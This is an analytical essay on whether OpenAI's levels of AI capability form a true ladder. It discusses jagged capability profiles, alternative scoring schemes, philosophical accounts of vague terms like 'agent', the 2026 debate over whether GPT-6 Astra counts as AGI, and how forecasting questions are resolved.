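System Y could be a program that proves new theorems but can't complete a three-day errand. System Z could be a delivery robot. Together the four systems have two errors in 16 entries. Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility is 1 minus the share of errors, which gives 1 − 2/16 = 0.875, just below the customary minimum of 0.90.

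Even 0.875 overstates how well the categories form a ladder, because no system meets the organisation category and so that column can't contain an error. Without it, the coefficient falls to 1 − 2/12, or about 0.83. An evaluator who ignored the ladder and guessed the most common answer in each column would make only four errors. Using the ladder cuts that to two, a 50% reduction, but researchers usually want at least 60%.

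Reordering the categories wouldn't help. W is only a reasoner and Z is only an agent, so any order would misplace at least one of them.

Properly testing whether the categories form a ladder would require dozens of systems and some allowance for bad luck. When a test has only 20 tasks, most scores near the pass mark are inconclusive, so a system that is an agent could narrowly fail the agent test, pass the innovator test and appear to be out of order. A few such results scattered across many systems would be consistent with a ladder. Many systems with the same pattern as Y would be much stronger evidence against one.

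### Systems that may already be out of order

Narrow systems are the clearest exceptions. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that surprised experts. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives it a higher grade for creativity than it gives the language models of 2024. If a new strategy for chess counts as an innovation, AlphaZero's pattern is 0010. It also fails level one, because it can't hold a conversation. The protein program AlphaFold can't hold a conversation either, though it has certainly aided invention. A driverless taxi is an agent by OpenAI's short wording, but it isn't built to solve physics problems.

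One fair defence of the ladder is that OpenAI meant it for general-purpose systems like its own. A Guttman scale is always a claim about a particular population, and skills that form a ladder among schoolchildren may not form one among accountants. But the scale is then much less informative about AI as a whole. A country that watched only for general-purpose agents could miss an important discovery made by a system that had skipped the earlier levels.

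Some general-purpose systems may be exceptions too. The aerofoil project that sounded like an innovator to Altman's interviewer came up in November 2024, two months before OpenAI launched what it called its first agent. GPT-6 Astra is a more important case. It solves unfamiliar problems better than most people and has proved new theorems, so there is a good case for calling it a reasoner and, at least in mathematics, an innovator. Whether it is an agent depends on the pass mark. It probably completes more than half of three-day tasks like METR's, but fewer than four in five. Astra's pattern is therefore 1110 if an agent has to succeed half the time and 1010 if the threshold is four times in five.

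An evaluator could therefore create or remove an exception by moving a pass mark. Astra solved only two of the 68 Erdős problems in the official run, and it counts as an innovator only because nobody expects an innovator to solve most of the open problems it tries. There's no obvious way to compare solving 3% of open conjectures with completing 50% of three-day tasks, so evaluators can't use the data to set one category's pass mark relative to another's.

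The order of the categories also depends on how they are worded. An innovator must be an agent if it explores a phenomenon over a long period, as Altman described, but not if it merely "aids in invention". An AI organisation must include agents on any wording because it has to act for months, but it doesn't have to innovate, since a bakery can sell the same bread for decades. On Altman's stricter wording, the categories look more like a fork than a ladder, with agents leading to innovators on one branch and organisations on the other.

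### Uneven abilities and how to add them up

A system can also be uneven within a single category. Researchers call its profile jagged when its abilities are far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. The best-known attempt to measure such a profile is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as an AI that equals or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its abilities and its performance in each. Its ten domains of ability come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's test results correlate. Each domain is worth up to ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

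| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models score zero on the tests of memory storage, which include recalling the gist of a story and continuing to follow a user's preferences without a reminder.

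The total is an average, so it can hide a missing ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage. It gets nine points for speed, although it's doubtful that a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects that simple averaging treats abilities as if strength in one could make up for the absence of another.

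The overall result can depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose a system is at the 90th percentile of human performance for nine abilities and at the 10th for one. Here are four ways to summarise its performance.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the ten scores and divide by ten | 82 |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root | 72 |
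| Harmonic mean | Divide ten by the sum of 1/score | 50 |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 10 |

The system looks excellent on an ordinary average, but it fails a rule that every ability must reach the 50th percentile. Both results are correct. The lowest score is the better guide when the work always requires all ten abilities, as driving requires both sight and steering, or when nobody else is there to do what the system can't, as in a shop it has to run without staff. The average is closer to the truth if a user can give the tasks that need the weak ability to somebody else.

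The objection to averaging doesn't affect what Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI, because a system can reach 100 points only with full marks in every domain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition this way and concludes that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues tested don't qualify. But scores below 100 can mislead. A system with full marks for everything except memory storage, where it got none, would score 90 points. A reader could take that to mean "nearly AGI", even though the system would forget each working day by the next morning. A harness that stores notes might fill part of the gap, though Reynolds regards external retrieval as a way of faking a lasting memory.

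Systems with jagged profiles can still be ranked. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so any sensible method of combining the scores puts GPT-5 ahead. The ranking becomes uncertain only when each of two systems scores higher than the other in some domain.

Even a perfect score wouldn't place a system in OpenAI's upper categories, because Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure the mental abilities of one educated person and left out specialised professional skills. They also warn that the score doesn't directly predict automation.

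### Profiles instead of levels

One alternative to a ladder is to grade several properties and leave them separate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, do this for agents, using scales from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is how far the system acts without outside direction.
- Efficacy is how much the system can change, combined with where it acts. A system with a few limited actions in the physical world gets the same grade as one with a larger effect that works only through people.
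- Goal complexity runs from a single direct goal to many subgoals that the system has to balance, and finally to goals it sets for itself.
- Generality runs from one task, such as a single game, to everything a human mind can do.

They graded four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
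| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

On all four scales, Claude ranks at least as high as ChatGPT and AlphaGo, and Waymo's car ranks at least as high as AlphaGo. In the other three pairs, each system ranks higher than the other on at least one scale. For example, Waymo's car is more autonomous than Claude and affects the physical world more directly, but Claude can do many more kinds of work. Averaging the grades would put the car slightly ahead, 3.5 to 3.25, but this assumes that one step of efficacy is worth the same as one step of generality.

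These profiles let a regulator respond to each property separately, for instance by requiring closer supervision of a system with high autonomy. They're less useful for measuring ability. Efficacy depends on what the owner connects the system to, so a mediocre program in charge of a power station could get a high grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a single model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings. They assigned the grades by judgement rather than by testing the systems, and none of the four scales measures whether a system's ideas are new.

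The OECD's broader indicators consist of nine scales with five levels each. At level five, AI can reproduce every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists built the scales, which another 25 researchers then reviewed. The experts used test results where these existed and their own judgement elsewhere. As of November 2024, they placed AI at level three on four scales (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and at level two on the other five (social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; handling objects; and robotic intelligence).

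The experts put the steps AI had already taken at the bottom of each scale and the remaining ones at the top, so current systems were bound to land near the middle. The similar numbers therefore don't mean that AI was about equally advanced in everything.

The ratings also don't describe any one system. The creativity rating comes from AlphaZero, the language rating from large language models, and the rating for handling objects from robotic arms in factories. Adding them together repeats the problem with the human panel on ARC-AGI-2, which combined the successes of different people. The OECD suggests that level five on all nine scales could be a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. A single system would have to reach level five on every scale for that to work, because otherwise nine specialised machines could meet the benchmark between them.

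The steps within each scale don't always come in order either. For problem solving, the OECD's level-two systems were older programs that plan logistics better than people can. Language models could already do some of what level three requires, such as solving problems stated in ordinary language, but the experts thought they made too many errors to be rated at that level. Astra's proofs have since made it hard to maintain the OECD's 2024 view that language models couldn't produce anything substantially different from existing human knowledge.

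An evaluator can also compare a profile with the demands of a particular job, without having to decide which system is better overall. In a later paper, the OECD does this with a "gap" index, which is lower when AI's abilities are closer to those an occupation requires. A system with no sense of touch has a large gap for nursing and almost none for bookkeeping.

### The case for a single order

Despite this unevenness, AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which equal 1 when models rank in the same order on two benchmarks and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds.

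This agreement allows Epoch to reduce many benchmarks to one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. However, few models have taken the same tests, because old models predate the new tests and new models are seldom given the old ones. Suppose one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how the two models compare, so Epoch can work out how much harder the hard test is than the easy one. According to Epoch AI, the index currently links 41 benchmarks this way.

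*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and finds the values that best predict the scores. The formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope a differs between benchmarks and controls how quickly scores rise with capability.

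The categories would form a ladder if a single level of general capability determined everything a model can do, because any model capable enough for a hard category would also be capable enough for the easier ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives this idea some support. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between models. The best combination explained about half, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. However, Epoch had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

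The next component was much weaker and only borderline significant, but it is directly relevant to OpenAI's order. Models with a high value were relatively good at agent tasks, such as those in the simulated software company, and relatively bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 had the lowest. The main departure from a single order was therefore that some models were better at acting and others at solving difficult problems. Epoch takes this as slight evidence that developers have to work on each ability separately, rather than improving one underlying ability that lifts the rest.

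Researchers haven't agreed on how many underlying abilities there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 analysis found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only one. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities somebody has. A group of models can therefore have a strong general factor even if they all lack the same ability. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both lacked memory storage.

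A correlation of 0.68 also allows many exceptions. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with that correlation will rank two models in opposite orders about a quarter of the time. This probably happens more often among models of the same generation. Epoch's data include models released years apart, and a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything, which raises the correlation. Similarly, shoe size predicts vocabulary quite well among children aged four to fourteen, but not in a class of ten-year-olds.

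The index also provides little information about the systems least likely to fit the ladder. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes Epoch's warning that narrow models may get a low score even if they are very capable in their own field. AlphaFold, for example, can't answer the questions in most of these benchmarks. A single ranking also fails when people are added to it. In 2025, leading models scored far above skilled people from outside the field on GPQA Diamond, while OpenAI's o3 scored far below the average person on ARC-AGI-2. A single score can't place the same person both below and above the models. This is a particular problem for the reasoner category, which is defined by comparison with people.

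The index gives an order but no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. A ladder needs only an order, so the lack of a unit doesn't affect whether one exists. But nobody has shown which value of the index, if any, corresponds to becoming an agent or an innovator.

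### What the driving levels do differently

OpenAI's scale resembles the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering society. They run from zero to five.

| Level | What the car does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the driving | Everything |
| 1 | One function, such as controlling the speed | Everything else |
| 2 | Several functions together, such as steering and speed | Watches the road throughout |
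| 3 | All the driving in certain conditions | Stays ready to take over |
| 4 | All the driving in certain conditions | Nothing while those conditions last |
| 5 | All the driving everywhere | Nothing |

The levels of driving automation form a ladder by design, because each one transfers more of the same job from the driver to the car. Google DeepMind's performance bands also form a ladder, because a system that beats 90% of skilled adults must also beat half of them. OpenAI's levels describe different jobs, so their definitions don't guarantee that a system will meet them in order.

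Even the driving levels have misled people about the order of development. Level three is often criticised because it lets drivers stop watching the road but requires them to take over when the car asks. People are bad at this, because their attention wanders when they have nothing to do. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, saw this happen in its own tests, so it skipped the level and aimed directly for cars that need no driver. SAE had said in an early version of the standard that the levels don't imply an order of market introduction.

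Critics also say that people mistake the levels for grades of quality. Most people would find a level-two car that helps its driver on almost any motorway more useful than a level-four shuttle that follows one quiet route without a driver. A higher level isn't always a sensible goal either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who adapted their autonomy scale from SAE's, argue that full autonomy is undesirable for AI agents unless people have strictly limited what the system can do and affect.

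OpenAI's categories would form a ladder if each level also included the requirements of the levels below it. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a rule of this kind, though without any data. A system reaches a level only if it meets that level's threshold for every family of tasks. Its score for each family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. If the thresholds never fall from one level to the next, a system at level four also satisfies levels two and three.

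Under such a rule, one weakness can hide a system's other results. If an agent had to succeed on 80% of three-day tasks, Astra would remain at level two, the same level as a system that had never proved a new theorem. Chojecki treats the full list of scores as more important than any single number derived from it. For OpenAI's categories, that would mean publishing four results with the pass mark used for each. Astra would then appear as 1010 or 1110, and readers could see that the difference came from the pass mark for agents.

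## Why do careful judges disagree about the same system?

Two evaluators can accept every published result about GPT-6 Astra and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because one requires it to complete 50% of its three-day tasks and the other requires 80%.

Judges can disagree because a measurement is missing, because a word is vague, or because they want the word for different purposes. Suppose two people are arguing about whether a booking system is an agent. If one expects it to fail at a ten-hour job and the other expects success, they can give it some ten-hour jobs and find out. If both know that it manages ten hours and fails at twenty, but they disagree about whether ten is enough, more testing won't help and they need to agree on a cutoff. If one is deciding whether to buy the system and the other whether to regulate it, they may reasonably want different cutoffs.

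A good way to tell these cases apart is to ask each judge what result would change their mind. A judge who can name one disagrees at least partly about facts. Such a disagreement can last for years even though everyone knows what would settle it, because tests are expensive and small samples leave many scores inconclusive.

### Hours of work in place of grains of sand

Philosophers have studied vague words since antiquity through the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain of sand from a heap still leaves a heap, so by repeating the step we seem forced to call a single grain a heap. The same argument works for agents, with minutes of unattended work in place of sand:

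1. A system that can do 1,440 minutes of a person's work unattended (three eight-hour days) is an agent.
2. If a system that can do a certain number of minutes is an agent, so is a system that can do one minute less.
3. Therefore, a system that can do one minute of work is an agent.

Reaching the conclusion takes 1,439 applications of step 2, each of which looks harmless. The argument also works in reverse. If a one-minute system isn't an agent, and one more minute never makes the difference, then a three-day system isn't an agent either.

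Timothy Williamson and other philosophers think there is a sharp line, perhaps at 611 minutes, where step 2 is false, but that nobody can know where it is. On this view, the line depends on how everybody uses the word "agent", and slightly different usage would have moved it without our noticing, so anyone who named the right minute would be right only by luck. A dispute about a ten-hour system would therefore have a right answer that no test can reveal, and a careful evaluator should give verdicts only on systems far from the likely line. The view keeps ordinary logic intact, but it's hard to believe that people's loose use of "agent" has fixed a line to the minute.

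Another answer, which Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, is that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways. A statement containing the word is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose a system is an agent if its time horizon at a 50% success rate is above some line, and any line between eight and 24 hours is acceptable. Claude Opus 4.5, at just under five hours, is then not an agent. Astra is one, if the reported working week is its 50% horizon. The statement that Claude Opus 4.6 is an agent, at about 12 hours, is neither true nor false. Step 2 fails because every acceptable way of making the word precise draws a line somewhere, even though the lines differ.

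If we also leave the success rate open, Astra joins Opus 4.6 in the middle, because its 80% horizon may be under four hours. An evaluator who follows this approach needs three verdicts instead of two. But the range of acceptable cutoffs is itself vague, and nobody can say why eight hours is acceptable and seven and a half is not.

The third approach gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1, as in the fuzzy logic that engineers use. Suppose the degree to which a system is an agent rises evenly from 0 at eight hours to 1 at 24 hours. Opus 4.6 is then an agent to degree (12 − 8)/(24 − 8) = 0.25. Within that range, each extra minute adds 1/960, so each application of step 2 is about 99.9% true. Over 960 steps, the small shortfalls reduce the degree of truth from 1 to 0.

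Degrees of truth fit the feeling that systems become agents gradually, and they would let an evaluator publish a number instead of a label. But someone has to choose the endpoints and how the score rises between them, and a score of 0.25 looks more exact than anything people mean by "agent". Under the usual rules, a combined statement is also only as true as its weaker half, so at that score "Opus 4.6 is an agent and isn't an agent" comes out 25% true, though most people would call it simply false.

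For the categories in OpenAI's scale, the approach with several sharpenings seems the most useful, because readers can see exactly which choices a verdict depends on. But on all three views, measuring Opus 4.6 more precisely wouldn't settle whether a 12-hour system is an agent. People can settle it only by choosing a cutoff, as legislators do when they make 18 the age of adulthood. People don't mature overnight at 18, but the cutoff is useful because courts and shopkeepers need an answer.

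### Words that people want for different jobs

Deciding where a word applies is harder when people care about what it is used to praise. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as democracy and art "essentially contested". People use such a concept to credit something with a valuable achievement that has several parts, and they weigh the parts differently. They know that others dispute their use of the word, but all appeal to a shared model case. New circumstances can also change what the concept covers. Two people can agree about a country's elections and its extremes of wealth and still disagree about whether it is a democracy. Gallie thought such disputes could continue indefinitely without anyone being confused.

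The human mind is an obvious model for AGI, but people disagree about whether its knowledge, its ability to learn or its usefulness at work matters most. "Innovator" is a term of praise, so people will probably keep arguing about which ideas are good enough to earn a system that name. "Agent" is much less a term of praise, so disputes about agents should be easier to settle by agreeing on how many hours a system must work and how often it must succeed.

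The philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a loose concept with a precise one made for a particular job. Physicists did this when they replaced warmth with temperature. A cellar can feel warm in winter and cool in summer even though a thermometer shows the same reading, and an engineer needs the reading. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and as simple as possible. An explication can do its job well or badly, but it can't be true or false.

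People define "agent" differently depending on what they need the definition for. A company that wants to delegate its travel bookings might require success on 80% of three-day tasks. A regulator who wants early warning might count a system that succeeds on only 10%, because a false alarm would do less harm than a missed danger. A researcher who tracks progress might prefer a threshold of 50%, because it takes fewer tasks to estimate. Astra could meet the regulator's and the researcher's definitions but not the company's, and the three would not disagree as long as each stated their definition.

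### One claim under five definitions

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Aguilera Briones developed DAF-AGI, a framework for comparing definitions of AGI, and used it to examine the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones reconstructed this claim from public arguments of 2023 to 2025, rather than quoting any one person, and judged it on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

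| Family of definitions | What counts as the achievement | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beating people at a set of tasks | Can be certified, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic | Replacing people in most paid work | Undecided, for lack of evidence about jobs |
| Levels | A place on a scale of performance and generality, such as Google DeepMind's | Not certified; the systems were only "emerging" |
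| Psychological | Matching an educated adult across all mental abilities | Not certified; memory storage was too weak |
| Learning efficiency | Learning unfamiliar tasks as people do | Not certified; the best 2025 contest entry got 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |

The claim and the psychological definition both refer to a well-educated adult, which makes the claim sound more demanding than it is. To meet the psychological definition, a system must match that adult across the full range of abilities, whereas a supporter of the claim can choose the tasks, so a system can pass even if it can't remember anything from the day before.

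Aguilera Briones also graded each family of definitions on five criteria, including whether it can be turned into a test and whether it specifies the comparison group. The performance family was the only one that certified the claim, but it did worst, with a low grade on four of the five criteria. DAF-AGI therefore rated it the least suitable for a public verdict.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the claim already uses a performance definition and was bound to do best under one. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring. He acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other evaluators would give the same grades, and calls the paper a plausibility argument, not an empirical validation. The low ARC-AGI-2 score no longer counts against the best systems, because Claude Opus 5 has since scored 90.4%. But the main point doesn't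 depend on the grades, because a judge who cares about task performance and one who cares about the full range of abilities could agree on every score and still reach opposite verdicts.

Defenders of the claim could reply that a system deserves the name if it does most of an educated adult's paid work, whatever its memory is like. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but treats it as an argument for choosing a performance or economic definition. The reply can't show that the claim is true under the other definitions.

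### Whether to give up the goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, go further and argue that researchers should stop organising their work around AGI. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

Because researchers all use the same word, they have an illusion of consensus about their goal and never discuss what they actually want to build. Vague goals also lead to bad science. If nobody has specified what a system is supposed to achieve, almost any result can look like progress, and no experiment can show that the attempt failed. It is also easier to decide what an experiment was testing after seeing the results.

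Two more traps concern how researchers choose goals. They may present a goal as purely technical when it depends on values. Any definition of intelligence, for instance, depends on a choice about which abilities are worth having. Researchers may also adopt a goal because of money, fashion or luck. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's emphasis on "economically valuable work", which reduces scientific and social questions to an economic measure. They also worry that ARC-AGI encourages people to chase high scores.

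The paper calls the fifth trap "generality debt". A team that promises a general tool can postpone deciding what the tool is for, who should benefit and how to test it, but those decisions become harder later. The sixth trap is excluding communities and academic disciplines from decisions about the goals of AI research. The paper recommends pursuing several specific goals at once and having a wider group of people choose them.

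The argument is strongest when somebody has to judge a system. A hospital can test whether a system reads X-rays as accurately as its radiologists, but it can't do much with a claim that the system is 80% of the way to AGI. A vague goal can still bring people together. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the AI pioneer Ben Goertzel recalls that anyone who talked about building thinking machines in the 1990s was taken for "a nutcase". The AGI label helped people like him pursue an unfashionable idea. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves suggest that, if the field needs a unifying goal, it could be to support and benefit human beings, though people would disagree about that at least as much as they do about AGI.

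### The argument over Astra

All three kinds of disagreement appeared when OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026. Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", and Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials.

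Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must do better than people at most paid work and, as Business Standard explains, do it without constant direction. Nobody has published a measurement of whether Astra meets both conditions. OpenAI didn't include GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, in the launch materials. Tech Trenches thinks the omission is worth asking about, but concedes that even a high GDPval score wouldn't prove that Astra was AGI, since the tasks are much shorter than whole jobs.

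Outside results were mixed. According to Live Science, Astra tied with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Artificial Analysis's general index and scored below it on that company's version of GDPval. These results are evidence against a large improvement in office work, but they compare Astra with other models, and the charter requires a comparison with people.

The published numbers also changed. A draft for reporters listed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%, and *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) used that figure, but OpenAI's website later showed 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers cited by Live Science attributed OpenAI's shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to get the highest score. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores match ARC Prize's results for Astra at maximum and high reasoning effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the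 better of two genuine results. That is still a reason to state the effort setting beside the score. OpenAI also changed Astra's reported rate of made-up answers from 4.2% to 2.0% and back, which the effort settings on ARC-AGI-3 can't explain.

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published his objections in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on the day of the launch. He called the system impressive and was pleased that it builds symbolic models of unfamiliar games, an approach he had promoted for years. But he questioned how robust this ability is, and expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He labelled the post very tentative, and noted that enthusiasts had been given early access to Astra while sceptics had not. His doubt about robustness is a factual disagreement that people could resolve by giving Astra messy, unfamiliar work. More testing wouldn't resolve his complaint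 a few days later, reported in Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), that announcing AGI without first defining it muddies the debate.

ARC Prize also declined to call Astra AGI, although it had just given Astra the highest score on its test. It had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Part of the reason is that the test's games don't resemble the open-ended real world, and ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation next. It also uses the term AGI for a different purpose than OpenAI does. Its definition requires learning as efficiently as people do, which helps identify what current AI still lacks. A system that could take over most paid work, but only after enormous amounts of training, could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter and still not meet ARC Prize's.

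Hindustan Times reports that Altman had dismissed the term AGI a few days before the launch, complaining that it was badly defined and had become "irrelevant" marketing language at best. In July he had used the term himself, telling a podcast that AGI was very close, as 龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. His later remark is about whether the term is useful, so someone could agree with it and still agree with Brockman about everything Astra can do. Brockman called AGI a "mission concept", and a term used to motivate a company's staff can be much vaguer than one used to inform its customers.

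People who thought AGI had arrived also disagreed about when. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in the year Brockman had described himself as "70 to 80% there". This treats AGI as a matter of degree, so it may not have arrived in any particular month. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced AGI in September, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that he had already dated it to March. R&D World describes his definition at that time as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, which is an unusually easy standard to meet. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, so AGI by his definition would not have reached OpenAI's level for organisations.

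Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, puts the arrival of AGI years earlier. He told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. In his view, AGI arrived with systems that mastered language, because people could then ask them to do almost anything. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, objects that an intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet to learn. The two could agree about what language models can do and how much text they need, and still disagree about which of these facts matters for AGI.

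| Disagreement | Kind | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Astra copes with messy, open-ended work | Missing measurement | Independent tests on such work |
| Whether Astra meets OpenAI's charter | Missing measurement, then vagueness about "most" work | Comparisons with people across many jobs, and an agreed share |
| In which month of 2026 AGI arrived, given one definition | Vagueness | A line that people agree on |
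| Whether AGI means paid work, efficient learning or open-ended language use | Different purposes | A separate name for each |
| Whether the term is worth using | Different purposes | Saying what decision the word is meant to inform |

### Moving the goalposts

Supporters of AI often complain that critics demand a harder test each time a machine passes one. The investor Marc Andreessen made a version of this complaint in the first half of 2026. TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago* quotes him as saying that AI "blew right through" the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The test had been a standard goal for about six decades, and he thought society had barely noticed. Musser agrees that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance, such as the victories at chess and Go.

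A common reply is that the test didn't really measure the ability it was meant to measure. Among people, for example, skill at chess seemed to go with general intelligence, so many expected that a machine would need it to win. Then programs that could do nothing but play chess won by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

Passing a test is stronger evidence of an ability when systems without that ability rarely pass. Suppose researchers give a new program a 10% chance of being generally intelligent. They expect 90% of generally intelligent programs to win at chess, but only 5% of narrow ones. A win then raises the chance to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%. If they later learn that 60% of narrow programs can win, the same win raises the chance to only 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%. The researchers would then be right to want a different test, even though the program passed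 the first one.

A critic can use this reply after every test, which weakens it. It is more convincing if the critic can name something important that the successful system still can't do. It also helps if the critic explained the test's limits beforehand and applies any new rule only to later results. Aguilera Briones similarly asks whether a definition's threshold is fixed in advance and whether changes are recorded publicly.

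ARC Prize does fairly well by these standards. It publishes each new test as a separate version and leaves the old scores in place, and it explained the limits of ARC-AGI-3 before Astra passed it. But it designs its tests to measure the remaining gap between current AI and AGI, so it will keep making harder ones for as long as it can find a gap. It may therefore not announce AGI for a long time, even after another high score.

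AI companies can also make the standard easier to meet. Musser thinks the leading companies are now trying to erase the boundary that researchers used to defend. Huang's standard, a billion-dollar app, is much easier to meet than what most people mean by AGI. OpenAI's charter still has its old definition of AGI, but at the launch Brockman offered his personal judgement instead of evidence that Astra met that definition.

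The best protection against either charge is to write the test down early. At the end of 2024, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet on ten specific tasks. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had completed any of the ten, and that he would like to see whether Astra could make progress on them.

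## How much do forecasts depend on where the line is drawn?

Marcus and Brundage chose specific tasks so that they could later agree on who had won. Forecasters call a prediction resolvable if its outcome can be settled in this way. It needs a date, a source that will show whether the event happened, and a rule for doubtful cases. "AI agents will arrive soon" has none of these. A resolvable version might be "METR will publish an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours for some system by the end of 2027", with the rule that the lowest figure counts if METR publishes several for the same system. That rule would have mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR calculated several very different horizons for it.

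A forecast can depend more on the criteria than on the event itself. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten asked whether an "AI created song" could include one that a person composed and an AI only sang, and gave estimates ranging from about 80% to 5% depending on the answer. A forum post, *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, recommends events that people care about and can forecast easily, ideally ones that depend only on what the AI can do.

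### Two questions on Metaculus

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict when events will happen, and the site combines their answers. Two of its most popular questions ask when the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one will appear. The table shows what a system has to do to qualify as each, using the original wording of the "weakly general" question.

| Type of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
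|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on sentences that require common sense to understand | Average 90% on questions from many fields, with at least 75% in each |
| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
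| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

In both the weak and the strong versions, a single system has to pass all four tests. A typical graduate could easily pass the weak tests, but the strong tests only have to be ones that some people could pass.

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* also has the three parts of a resolvable question. The date is when somebody first publicly describes the system and its abilities. The source is a demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote. As the title shows, Metaculus first called this system AGI and later "weakly general". A reader who kept following the label "AGI" would have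 switched to a much harder test without noticing.

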